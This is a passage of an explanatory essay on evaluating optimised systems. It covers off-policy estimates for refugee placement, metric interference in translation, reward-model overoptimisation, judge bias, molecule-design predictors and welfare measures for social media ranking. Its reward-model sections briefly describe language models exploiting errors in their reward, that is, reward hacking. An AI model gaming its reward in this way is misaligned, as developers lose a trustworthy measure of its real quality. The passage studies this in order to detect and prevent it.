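The newer models are Bayesian, and the argument for them is more exact. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different effects are before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. Its prediction for each place is the average of the possible true values, weighted by how plausible they are after the update. The choice of place depends only on the data, which the predictions already take into account, so choosing the highest prediction does not make it too high on average.

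The group acknowledges that this depends on a reasonable prior, as it did in the ten-city example. A general-purpose prior for decision trees is not based on knowledge about refugees.

Fitting a separate model for each place can also produce a false gain, which counts against their explanation. A small town's model is fitted to few cases, so shrinkage flattens its predictions more than those for a large city. Even if education helps equally in both places, the city's model will show a strong effect of education and the town's model a weak one. The optimiser will then assign educated people to the city and less educated people to the town, and the predicted gain will not be real. The false gain in the ridge regression example arose in the same way. Using one shared model for all the small places, as the group did in its newer set-up, reduces this risk because those places share one estimate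 of how much education matters.

The observed outcomes cannot show which effect was larger. For the 2018 models, the AIPW correction was −3.6 points without pooling and +2.1 points with it, both small compared with standard errors of about 7 points. Cautious predictions remain a plausible explanation, but an analyst should check the predictions against outcomes before relying on them.

### Building a policy that is easier to evaluate

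An analyst can reduce the noise before the evaluation starts by choosing a policy that the past data can test.

The simplest way to reduce the standard error is to pool rare actions. If an analyst groups 40 equally likely places into ten groups of four, about 100 of 1,000 people will match instead of 25, and the standard error falls from 9.6 to 4.8 points. The policy then recommends a group, and the place within it is assigned at random. The agency has to use the policy in that form, because the estimate does not apply to a version that picks the best place within each group. For the 2018 refugee models, pooling the small places lowered the predicted gain by less than one point and reduced the standard error of the IPW estimate from 7.4 to 6.9 points.

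Staying close to past practice also helps. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, IPW failed in 8% of settings when strongly selective past decisions followed the same scores as the new policy, and in 32% when they followed unrelated scores. But an example based on the mathematics of the 2025 paper by Bastani and colleagues shows that moving everyone a smaller distance from past practice does not by itself make a gain easier to prove.

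Suppose an organisation used to send a reminder to a random half of 2,000 people. Reminders raise the response rate by 10 points among 1,000 of them and by 2 points among the others. For a yes-or-no outcome evaluated with AIPW, each person adds a variance of about 1 to the estimate of the reminder's effect. The organisation can now compare three policies with its old practice:

| Policy | True gain, in points | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
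|---|---|---|---|
| Remind everyone | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Remind 75% of both groups | 1.5 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| Remind all of the responsive group and 60% of the other | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Halving every change halves both the gain and its standard error, so the evidence is no stronger. The last policy does better because it makes large changes where the benefit is large compared with the noise, and small ones elsewhere. Its true gain is 0.4 points lower but easier to distinguish from noise. Bastani and colleagues prove that the policies with the best trade-off between the size and certainty of the gain all have this form, and that all of them except the one with the highest expected gain make some decisions partly at random.

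Their method estimates each person's likely benefit and noise from training data, then computes a range of policies, from the one with the most certain gain to the one with the largest. They tested it on data from a trial in which about 680,000 pharmacy patients received either one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. Choosing the message with the highest prediction for each patient gave a predicted 20% increase in vaccinations. When they evaluated this policy with inverse probability weighting (IPW) on about 203,000 held-out patients, the increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. A policy from their method also achieved an increase of about 3.5%, but this one was statistically significant. That policy gave nearly half of the patients a fixed message and randomised the rest among a few good ones.

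In the trial, honest random forests produced a large overestimate on real data in which past decisions were randomized. The evidence for the new method is less firm. Bastani and colleagues evaluated the whole range of policies on the test patients and appear to have picked their example because it passed the significance test there, which would overstate its significance. They advise practitioners to choose one policy in advance and provide a formula for choosing it based on the desired gain and level of certainty.

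They also simulated refugee matching with 9,455 test cases. The predictor estimated very large gains whether or not any were possible. When no gain was possible, no policy from their method showed a significant improvement. When some places suited certain refugees slightly better, their policy's gain was significant at the 99% level, while the usual policy's similar gain was not significant.

### Testing the policy in a randomised trial

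In a randomised trial, chance decides which people the policy will place, so many more outcomes measure its effect directly. The difference is largest when there are many actions. Suppose 1,000 people are equally likely to go to any of Switzerland's 26 cantons. Only about 38 would go to the canton that a new policy would choose for them, and if 26% of those found work, the standard error of that rate would be about 7 percentage points. Suppose instead that a trial placed 500 people using the policy and 500 using the old practice. If their employment rates were 26% and 15%, as in the Swiss simulation, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

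In the Swiss trial of GeoMatch, the comparison group is assigned in the traditional way, according to Stanford University. The Global Compact on Refugees reports that the trial includes more than 1,000 families. That should be enough to detect a gain close to 11 points, but the results do not appear to have been published yet.

Those results will measure the effect of giving officers a recommendation, since the officers decide how to act on it, as Stanford HAI notes. If they follow half of the recommendations and each of those raises the chance of work by 11 percentage points, the trial will show a gain of about 5.5 points. The two groups may also compete for places. If refugees with a recommendation take openings that would have suited people in the other group, the difference between the groups will be larger than the gain from using the algorithm for everyone.

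J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* describes simulations on past data as showing potential, and a randomised trial as the way to find out whether the gains are real. An agency that cannot run a full trial can still randomise some decisions, for example by choosing at random among places with nearly equal predictions, and record the probability of each assignment. The expected loss in outcomes is small, and the agency can then use the outcomes and recorded probabilities from each new group of arrivals to evaluate the next policy.

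## Choosing a second metric when the algorithm produces new outputs

Some algorithms write or design something, such as a translation, a chatbot answer or a molecule, instead of choosing from a list of actions. Inverse probability weighting needs past cases in which someone took the action the new policy would take. These algorithms have almost no such cases, because an earlier system is very unlikely to have produced exactly the same text or molecule.

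Human ratings or laboratory tests can supply the missing outcomes, but they are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often score outputs with a learned metric, a model trained to predict the results of such ratings or tests. Many also use a metric to produce the outputs, for example by generating several candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. If they evaluate with the same metric, it is both the design predictor and the evaluation predictor. The usual remedy is to evaluate with a second metric.

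### When a second metric gives the right answer

A second metric measures the gain correctly only if it does not share the first metric's errors. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* points out that researchers often rely on this condition without stating it.

Suppose a system generates 20 candidate translations and keeps the one with the highest score on metric A. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. Choosing by A then raises A's score by 2.64 on average but true quality by only 1.32. If metric B's errors have the same variance but are independent of A's, B's score also rises by 1.32, matching the true gain. If the two metrics share half of their error variance, B's score rises by 1.98 and overstates the gain by half.

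The correlation between the metrics is 0.5 with independent errors and 0.75 with partly shared ones. But a high correlation does not prove that metrics share errors, because if both metrics were more accurate, with independent errors of variance 1/3, their correlation would also be 0.75. B would then measure the gain correctly again. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs human ratings of some ordinary outputs, which show whether both metrics tend to be too high on the same outputs.

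### Selecting translations with COMET

When a metric helps to produce outputs, its scores for them become distorted, and so do the scores of related metrics. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* calls this problem metric interference. In the clearest experiment, the model Tower-v2-7B translated from English into Chinese. It generated 20 candidates for each text, and a metric chose one by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which treats the other candidates as stand-ins for a human reference translation and picks the candidate with the highest average score against them. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next word at each step.

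COMET, BLEURT, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX are neural metrics, most of them trained on similar data. The other two, chrF and BLEU, count the characters or words a translation shares with a human reference.

| Metric | Greedy decoding | Chosen with COMET | Chosen with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
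| XCOMET, with reference | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX, with reference (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

Without interference, a COMET gain of more than one point would mean that people prefer the new system over 90% of the time. Five of the six other neural scores in the experiment also improved, but chrF and BLEU fell by about 3.5 and 4.3 points. In three other language directions, all the neural scores improved and chrF fell by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, so a developer who checked COMET against any other neural metric would have found apparent confirmation.

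Selection by COMET may not explain the whole fall in chrF and BLEU. When the researchers chose candidates with chrF, chrF rose by only 0.22 points, and choosing with BLEU slightly lowered BLEU. The 20 random candidates were therefore probably worse on average than the greedy translation. Picking one of the 20 at random would have been a better baseline for isolating the effect of the metric.

The scores of individual translations give stronger evidence of distortion. The researchers first compared Tower-v2-7B with the larger Tower-v2-70B, which improves translations without using a metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of texts. When the improvement came from choosing candidates with COMET, they moved in the same direction for about 63% of texts, and COMET rose while chrF fell for about 33%. Where chrF did not change, COMET was still almost 2 points higher on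 average. Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores similarly, but less strongly.

The researchers found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from the 2024 WMT, an annual machine translation competition. A Tower system that chose its translations with COMET came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair, but not in the human ranking.

Language models used as judges had the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, choosing candidates with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, also gave slightly higher scores to the translations Prometheus 2 had chosen, so evaluating with another judge would have supported an improvement that the translation metrics contradicted.

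Interference is usually weaker when developers use a metric only to filter training data. Selecting 80,000 training examples from 10 million with CometKiwi improved all nine scores in all four language directions. But selecting English–German examples with XCOMET raised the two XCOMET scores by about 2 to 3 points while lowering COMET by 3.9, CometKiwi by 6.6 and chrF by 11.

A fall in chrF or BLEU warns that the translations may be worse, but it does not measure by how much, because a good translation can score low if its words differ from the reference. These metrics also measure translation quality poorly in general, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues stress in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). The true effect of choosing translations with COMET could lie anywhere between the improvement in the neural scores and the decline in the word-overlap scores.

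### Correcting COMET with other metrics

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* also proposes a correction called MintAdjust, which replaces a translation's COMET score with one predicted from other metrics. The researchers trained a random forest on translations from a system that had not used COMET, to predict their COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. They then used the forest to score the system that had used COMET. If a translation's COMET score is unusually high but its other scores are not, the forest gives it a lower score than COMET does.

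They tested the correction on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024 by comparing the COMET-selected Tower system with its competitors. The scores below measure how closely each metric matched human raters on which system was better and how clear the difference was, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

| Metric | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
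| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

MintAdjust was barely better than COMET. The other neural metrics were no better than COMET, even though COMET had chosen the translations, so replacing it with one of them would not have improved the evaluation.

Another version of MintAdjust used only metrics that compare a translation with a reference, learned from all the other systems, and reached 0.8656. That was the highest of 18 versions on the same test data, so some of its advantage is probably luck. No version can remove an error that all its input metrics share, because those metrics are the forest's only information about quality.

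### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The same problem arose on a larger scale in the 2025 competition, WMT25. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 36 teams used MBR decoding. Nine separately mentioned quality estimation, which scores translations without a reference translation. There were too many systems for people to judge, so the organisers used automatic scores to choose about 18 for each language pair.

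The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined five metrics: XCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two language-model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). The organisers included the judges to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank, or use a metric to choose among candidates. They still warned that the preliminary ranking might favour such systems, and knew that some teams had used the same judging method as a training reward.

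One of those teams built Shy-hunyuan-MT and trained it with a larger version of XCOMET and a judge based on DeepSeek V3. Automatic metrics ranked it first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, but human raters placed it in the leading group in only three: Czech–Ukrainian, English–Italian and English–Korean. It was still the best of the small open systems in ten pairs, so the metrics mainly exaggerated its lead over other good systems.

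The next table compares places in the two rankings for translations from English. It counts only the 18 machine systems that people judged in each language pair. Algharb and Wenyiil used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, and Yolu used MBR. The organisers collected the Gemini and GPT-4.1 translations themselves, without reranking.

| System | Chinese | Japanese | Estonian | Egyptian Arabic |
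|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 → 2 | 1 → 7 | 1 → 5 | 1 → 12 |
| Algharb | 4 → 1 | 7 → 2 | 6 → 4 | 3 → 12 |
| Wenyiil | 2 → 4 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 16 |
| Yolu | 6 → 14 | 13 → 17 | 5 → 7 | 7 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 8 → 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 → 7 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 3 | 10 → 1 |

*The first number is the automatic place and the second the human place. Tied systems have the same place.*

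Reranking did not always inflate a system's place in the metric ranking. Yolu placed lower with human judges than with the metrics in all four pairs, but Algharb placed higher in three of them. Gemini, which did not rerank, also placed lower with human judges in Chinese. So knowing that a team reranked its translations is not enough to predict the error in its automatic score, and subtracting a standard penalty would have been unfair to Algharb.

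Several metrics can fail badly together, as they did for Egyptian Arabic. The top three systems in the automatic ranking received human scores of 3.2, 1.4 and 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, in tenth place, received 77.0. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and quality-estimation metrics would probably fail to penalise this because their input doesn't specify the expected language. Optimisation was not the only cause, since a public translation service that the organisers included received a human score of 1.7.

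The GPT-4.1 judge in AutoRank did detect the problem. Its instructions named the target language, and it ranked the same five systems at the top as the human raters did. The three trained metrics gave much better scores to other systems, and averaging all five metrics hid the disagreement. It would have been more informative to look at the metrics separately and send human raters the translations on which the metrics differed most.

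For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Developers who use reference-based metrics on the new data should also check where the references came from. WMT's (2026) instructions for metric developers describe them as machine translations that people edited or that an automatic process selected and reviewed. If a metric helped select a reference, comparing translations with that reference may reintroduce the metric's errors into the evaluation.

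### Reward models and a separate gold scorer

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. They then use its scores to train the chatbot or to choose among several answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true benefit changes as this optimisation becomes stronger. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised answers against the smaller models. Because the gold model defined what counted as a good answer, its scores measured the true result exactly.

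The gold score first rose and then fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising. For the method that generates n answers and keeps the best, they found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would write. For n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score is highest when d is α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

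Reward models with more parameters or more training data delayed the decline, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, while training four times on the same ones did not. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model also did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, and acted much like stopping early.

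The fall also shows a limit of the earlier example with metrics A and B. Gao and colleagues show that if a metric's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher quality on average, though quality rises less than the score. That model cannot explain a decline, so the errors under strong optimisation must be of a different kind. Two metrics can therefore agree well on ordinary answers but disagree on heavily optimised ones.

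A later experiment by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models and concentrated on the amount of training data. Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters and came from a different family of models than the reward models, which had 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used up to 300,000 comparisons. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that:

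true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Beyond a certain point, allowing more KL divergence cannot increase the possible gain, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to find better answers. Adding comparisons raises this limit only slowly. If every answer is relevant to the prompt, going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about a third. A curve based on this rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the measurements.

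Both experiments had a scorer that was right by definition, which developers do not have outside the laboratory. A second reward model that they call "gold" may share the first one's errors if both were trained on the same human comparisons. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes varied failures of MetricX that led to reward hacking during training for multilingual translation, meaning that the model learned to exploit errors in its reward.

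### Judges related to the training data

A judge can also be related to a system through the system's training data. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on example answers written by a large language model, then use a language model to judge the student. If the same large model writes the answers and judges the student, the student may have learned its style as well as its skill, and the judge may reward both.

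*Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) studied three such relationships, in which the judge was the model that wrote the training data, one was descended from the other, or both belonged to the same family. Judges favoured the student models related to them, and the researchers considered this bias harder to detect than those already known. It can arise without anyone optimising the judge's score, so a developer who checks only for explicit use of a metric will miss it.

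A high score from a judge related to the system it scores can still be correct. In the Egyptian Arabic test at WMT25, the GPT-4.1 judge gave GPT-4.1's own translations the second-highest score, and human raters put them first. The relationship is still a reason to seek independent evidence, which a different judge may not provide if both judges were trained on similar data.

### Control scores in molecule design

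Chemists who design drugs by computer often train a predictor to estimate whether a molecule will act on a particular protein, then generate molecules with high predicted activity. Only a laboratory test can show whether a new molecule works. In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz and colleagues (2019) looked for warning signs that can be found without a laboratory test.

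In one study, researchers split records of tested molecules into two halves and trained the design predictor on one half. They also trained two control predictors of the same type, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. The first control can reveal errors due to chance in fitting, and the second can also reveal errors due to the particular molecules in the training data. As the generators improved the design score, the control scores lagged behind, which suggested that the generators were exploiting errors in the design predictor.

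Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) offered a different explanation in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*. They showed that the predictors could already disagree about high-scoring molecules in the original data. With more suitable design and control predictors, the generated molecules scored well on both. They concluded that the predictors were at fault, not the generators.

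An analyst can separate the two explanations by measuring how far the predictors disagree before any optimisation. The measurement should use molecules from the original data that neither predictor was trained on, since a predictor tends to be more accurate on its training cases than on new ones. Suppose that those with a design score of 0.9 have an average control score of 0.6. If generated molecules with a design score of 0.9 also average 0.6 on the control, optimisation has not widened the gap. If they average 0.4, the generator has found molecules on which the predictors disagree more than usual.

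This comparison only works in the range of design scores that original molecules cover. If all the generated molecules have design scores above 0.99 and no original molecule does, the analyst has no baseline for them. The comparison also only addresses the cause of the gap. Even if the gap was there from the start, 0.9 may be a poor estimate of the chance that a new molecule works. Two predictors of the same type can also agree because they make the same mistake, as the straight-line models did in the earlier example.

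### A procedure for choosing the second metric

The following steps apply to text, molecules and other new outputs:

1. **List every metric that influenced the outputs.** Include those used to filter data, train the system, choose candidates and decide when to stop. Exclude these metrics and their close relatives from the final evaluation.

2. **Look for different training data and a different architecture.** A metric based on other human ratings, or on a different kind of evidence, is less likely to repeat the first metric's errors. Names are an unreliable guide. In the English–Chinese data from *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, CometKiwi had a correlation of 0.56 with COMET but 0.62 with the reference-free version of MetricX, which comes from another developer. The correlation between chrF and BLEU was 0.94, so the two together add little to either one.

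3. **Measure agreement on unoptimised outputs.** Have people rate a few hundred, and check whether the metrics are too high or too low on the same ones. Several people should rate each output, because an error in a single rating makes both metrics look wrong in the same direction. Some disagreement is normal. At WMT25, the organisers divided the systems' scores for each paragraph into ten groups, from worst to best, and in 24% of cases the metrics placed a translation at least six groups apart.

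4. **Try some deliberately bad outputs.** Kocmi and colleagues gave CometKiwi the untranslated source text, which scored 0.23, compared with 0.55 for human translations. The test should cover the failures that matter in the application, such as the wrong variety of Arabic.

5. **Repeat the comparison after optimisation.** Compare outputs with the same score on the first metric, and do so at several strengths of optimisation, since the metrics may diverge only at the highest. If the second metric falls while the first rises, the optimisation has probably gone too far. A developer who uses the second metric to choose the stopping point has made it part of the design, however, and needs another one for the final evaluation.

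6. **Have people or a laboratory test a random sample of the final outputs.** Testing only the best-looking examples would bring back the winner's curse.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) followed a similar plan for translation. It chose candidates with one version of CometKiwi, reported results on five other metrics and added a human evaluation for English–Japanese. The human evaluation and the other three metrics provide more independent evidence than MetricX and XCOMET, which is related to CometKiwi.

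The sample in the last step can also correct the metric's average. If the metric and the human ratings use the same scale:

corrected average = metric's average over all outputs + average of (human rating − metric score) in the sample

Suppose a metric gives 10,000 translations an average score of 88. In a random sample of 400, the average metric score is 87.5 and the average human rating is 80, a difference of 7.5, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 88 − 7.5 = 80.5. If the difference between the human rating and the metric score has a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error is 0.8. This is the same correction as in AIPW, except that the analyst decides which outputs people rate and therefore knows exactly how likely each output was to be rated. To estimate a gain, the analyst does the same for the old system's translations of the same texts.

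Collecting such a sample is often feasible. At WMT25, annotators made 326 to 450 judgements per system in the 14 language pairs with published timings. At the average speeds that Kocmi and colleagues report, this took about 2.5 to 12 hours of work per system.

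## Measuring welfare with outcomes the algorithm did not optimise

Suppose a resettlement agency runs a large randomised trial and finds that its algorithm raises employment at 90 days by 10 percentage points, as the developers predicted. The estimate is right, but the agency does not know whether the refugees are better off, because employment is only a proxy for their welfare. Some may have taken a poor job instead of a language course, or found work in a town where they know nobody.

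A reported gain can therefore differ from the gain in welfare for two reasons. If both are on the same scale:

reported gain − welfare gain = (reported gain − true gain in the proxy) + (true gain in the proxy − welfare gain)

Data splitting, estimates from observed outcomes and randomised trials reduce the first difference but not the second, however large the sample. Optimisation also tends to widen the second difference, because an algorithm that maximises only employment will select an option with a slightly higher chance of work, however much worse it is in other ways. For example, it would place a family in a town where nobody speaks its language and its chance of finding work is 42%, rather than in a town with many people from its country where the chance is 41%.

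Finding out whether this has happened takes a held-out measure, an outcome that nobody optimised, directly or indirectly, in building the policy.

### Four tests for a held-out measure

A held-out measure of welfare should pass four tests:

1. Nobody used it to train, tune or select the policy. If a team builds five versions and launches the one with the best wellbeing score, that score is part of the design.
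2. It comes from a different source than the target. If the same person or the same model supplies both, one mistake can affect both.
3. It is closer than the target to what people value. A website that optimises clicks could hold out the number of pages opened, but a rise in that number would reveal little about welfare.
4. The analyst chose it before seeing the results. If an algorithm has no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, at least one will still look significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time.

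The fourth test also applies to the wording of survey questions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large online platforms. It notes that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change.

### Rival measures of welfare

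Social media companies have tried most of the obvious candidates, so the evidence on them is unusually good.

User behaviour is easy to record, covers every user and does not depend on the wording of a question. People also give up time when they choose to return to a service. Judged by behaviour, ranking posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies, works well. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

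But behaviour over a few weeks can be a poor guide even to later behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active after one month but less active after two years. People may also keep returning to something they wish they used less. And behaviour usually fails the first test, because most platforms optimise for it.

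A survey can measure whether people want to see a post separately from whether they click on it. A platform can survey a random sample of users so that heavy users do not dominate the answers. But the answers depend on the wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others, and that on five-point scales they rarely choose less than a four. Several platforms also train models to predict survey answers, and once a ranking uses those predictions, answers to the same question are no longer a held-out outcome.

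Settings also let people state a preference, but few people change them. At Meta, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

People can also state general values instead of judging individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users put weights on 19 values from a psychological theory, such as caring and achievement. A language model labelled the values in each post, and the system reordered the user's own Twitter feed to match. In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, users could tell the new feed from the original, although this became harder when they adjusted several values. This is evidence that the controls work, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues call recognition a necessary condition, and a user could recognise her values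 in a feed that leaves her no better off.

Later wellbeing is closer to what most people care about, but an algorithm is only one of many influences on it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. An average effect close to zero can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users became worse off by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations.

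The welfare of other people counts too. If a ranking rewards hostile posts, writers may produce more of them, which affects everyone who reads those writers. An experiment that randomises individual readers will miss this effect, because both groups read posts by the same writers. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for whole communities, which leaves far fewer units to compare. People also agree less about which effects on others are good. A town's existing residents, for example, may disagree with refugees about what a successful placement is.

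### Judging Twitter's algorithm by survey answers

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used survey answers to study an algorithm that optimised for user behaviour. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. For each post, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel, whether it was political and, if so, which way it leaned. They also said whether they wanted to be shown posts like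 it, answering yes, no or indifferent.

The last question is a good held-out measure for Twitter's algorithm because the algorithm was built to predict engagement. The researchers also registered their main analyses in advance. Users wanted 64.8% of the algorithm's posts and 62.6% of the most recent ones, a small improvement. Among political posts, they wanted a smaller share of the algorithm's posts (55.7%) than of the most recent ones (59.8%). They rejected 22% of the algorithm's political posts and 16% of the most recent ones.

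Measuring behaviour alone would have given a much more favourable result. Cunningham and colleagues report that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

The posts the algorithm selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). The standard deviations are of users' averages in the chronological timeline.

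### A timeline chosen by the same answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a "stated preference" timeline. They scored each post 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept each user's ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. They had not registered this exploratory analysis in advance.

The new timeline is bound to do well on those answers. The two original lists shared two or three posts on average, which left a typical user about 18 to choose from. A user who said yes at the average rate would have done so for about 11 of them, so all ten chosen posts would score 1, compared with an average of 0.53 in Twitter's timeline and 0.51 in the chronological one. Even if every user had answered at random with the same overall odds, the chosen ten would have scored close to 1.

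A real platform could not score this well, because it would have to choose posts before users rated them. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated with the real answers at about 0.2. With a predictor that accurate, choosing ten posts from 18 would raise the average score by roughly 0.1, not 0.5. To measure the gain fairly, researchers would need new answers from the same users about posts chosen using a predictor.

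The other survey questions are more informative because the algorithm did not use their answers to choose posts, so a better result on them was not guaranteed. Compared with Twitter's timeline, the stated-preference timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility.

They also showed a possible drawback. The timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much as before towards the other side. Giving people what they ask for might therefore strengthen their existing views, although readers did not feel significantly different about either side than after reading Twitter's selection. The small pool of posts limits this conclusion, since Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them and there may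 have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from.

### Breaking ties by hostility

With only three possible answers, ties are common. If a user said yes to 16 posts, the original version picked ten of them at random. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties by how hostile the posts were to the other side, and report that this greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the user's own side.

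The fall in hostility is no longer independent evidence, because the algorithm used hostility to help select the posts. The comparison with random tie-breaking is still useful, because both versions have the same average score on stated preferences. Any difference in hostility between them was therefore achieved without lowering that score.

The result for exposure to the reader's own side is less independent than it looks. Under the survey's definitions, only left-leaning posts could be hostile to the right, and only right-leaning posts could be hostile to the left. Posts that attack a reader's opponents therefore come from her own side, and removing them reduces her exposure to that side automatically. Readers' feelings about the other party afterwards would be better evidence, as would hostility ratings from people whose answers had not influenced the selection.

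### Labels from the same reader and from GPT-4

In the stated-preference timeline, the same person supplied both the preference used to select a post and the ratings used to evaluate it. Suppose a reader in a bad mood rates a harmless post as angry and says she does not want to see posts like it. The simulated timeline drops the post and its average anger falls, although nobody else would have found the post angry, so errors like this exaggerate the benefit.

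Some of the link between the two answers is real. People may reject a post because it makes them angry. Only the reader can report how she feels, so the best check on that rating is to ask her again at another time. Other raters can help check ratings of the post's own properties.

Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label the posts using the same questions. It returned usable answers for 24,998 of 28,301 posts. The table gives the estimated effects of Twitter's algorithm relative to the chronological timeline, in standard deviations. The readers' column covers all posts, and the GPT-4 column covers only those with usable GPT-4 answers.

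| Property of the posts | Readers' labels | GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Happiness | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Anger, political posts only | 0.75 | 1.47 |

GPT-4 had no information about the reader's mood or politics, so its agreement with readers on anger, partisanship and hostility is good evidence that readers' personal errors did not produce these effects. The two disagreed about happiness, and GPT-4's judgments showed a much larger increase in anger among political posts. Readers and GPT-4 can still misread the text in the same way. Both might mistake a quoted insult for the poster's own, for example, and GPT-4 had no access to the pictures or linked pages that might have corrected the mistake.

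This check would be even more valuable for the stated-preference timeline, which selected posts using readers' own answers. It would lose its value if a future ranking selected posts using GPT-4's labels, for the same reason that a learned metric is a poor measure of the quality of translations selected with it.

### Five new rankings in a field experiment

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested rankings that do use such labels, but judged them by other outcomes. Their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included an American presidential election. The study assigned 9,386 users at random to a control group or to one of five rankings:

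- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that classifiers rated as constructive, for example because they showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down those that the classifiers rated as insulting, threatening or outraged.
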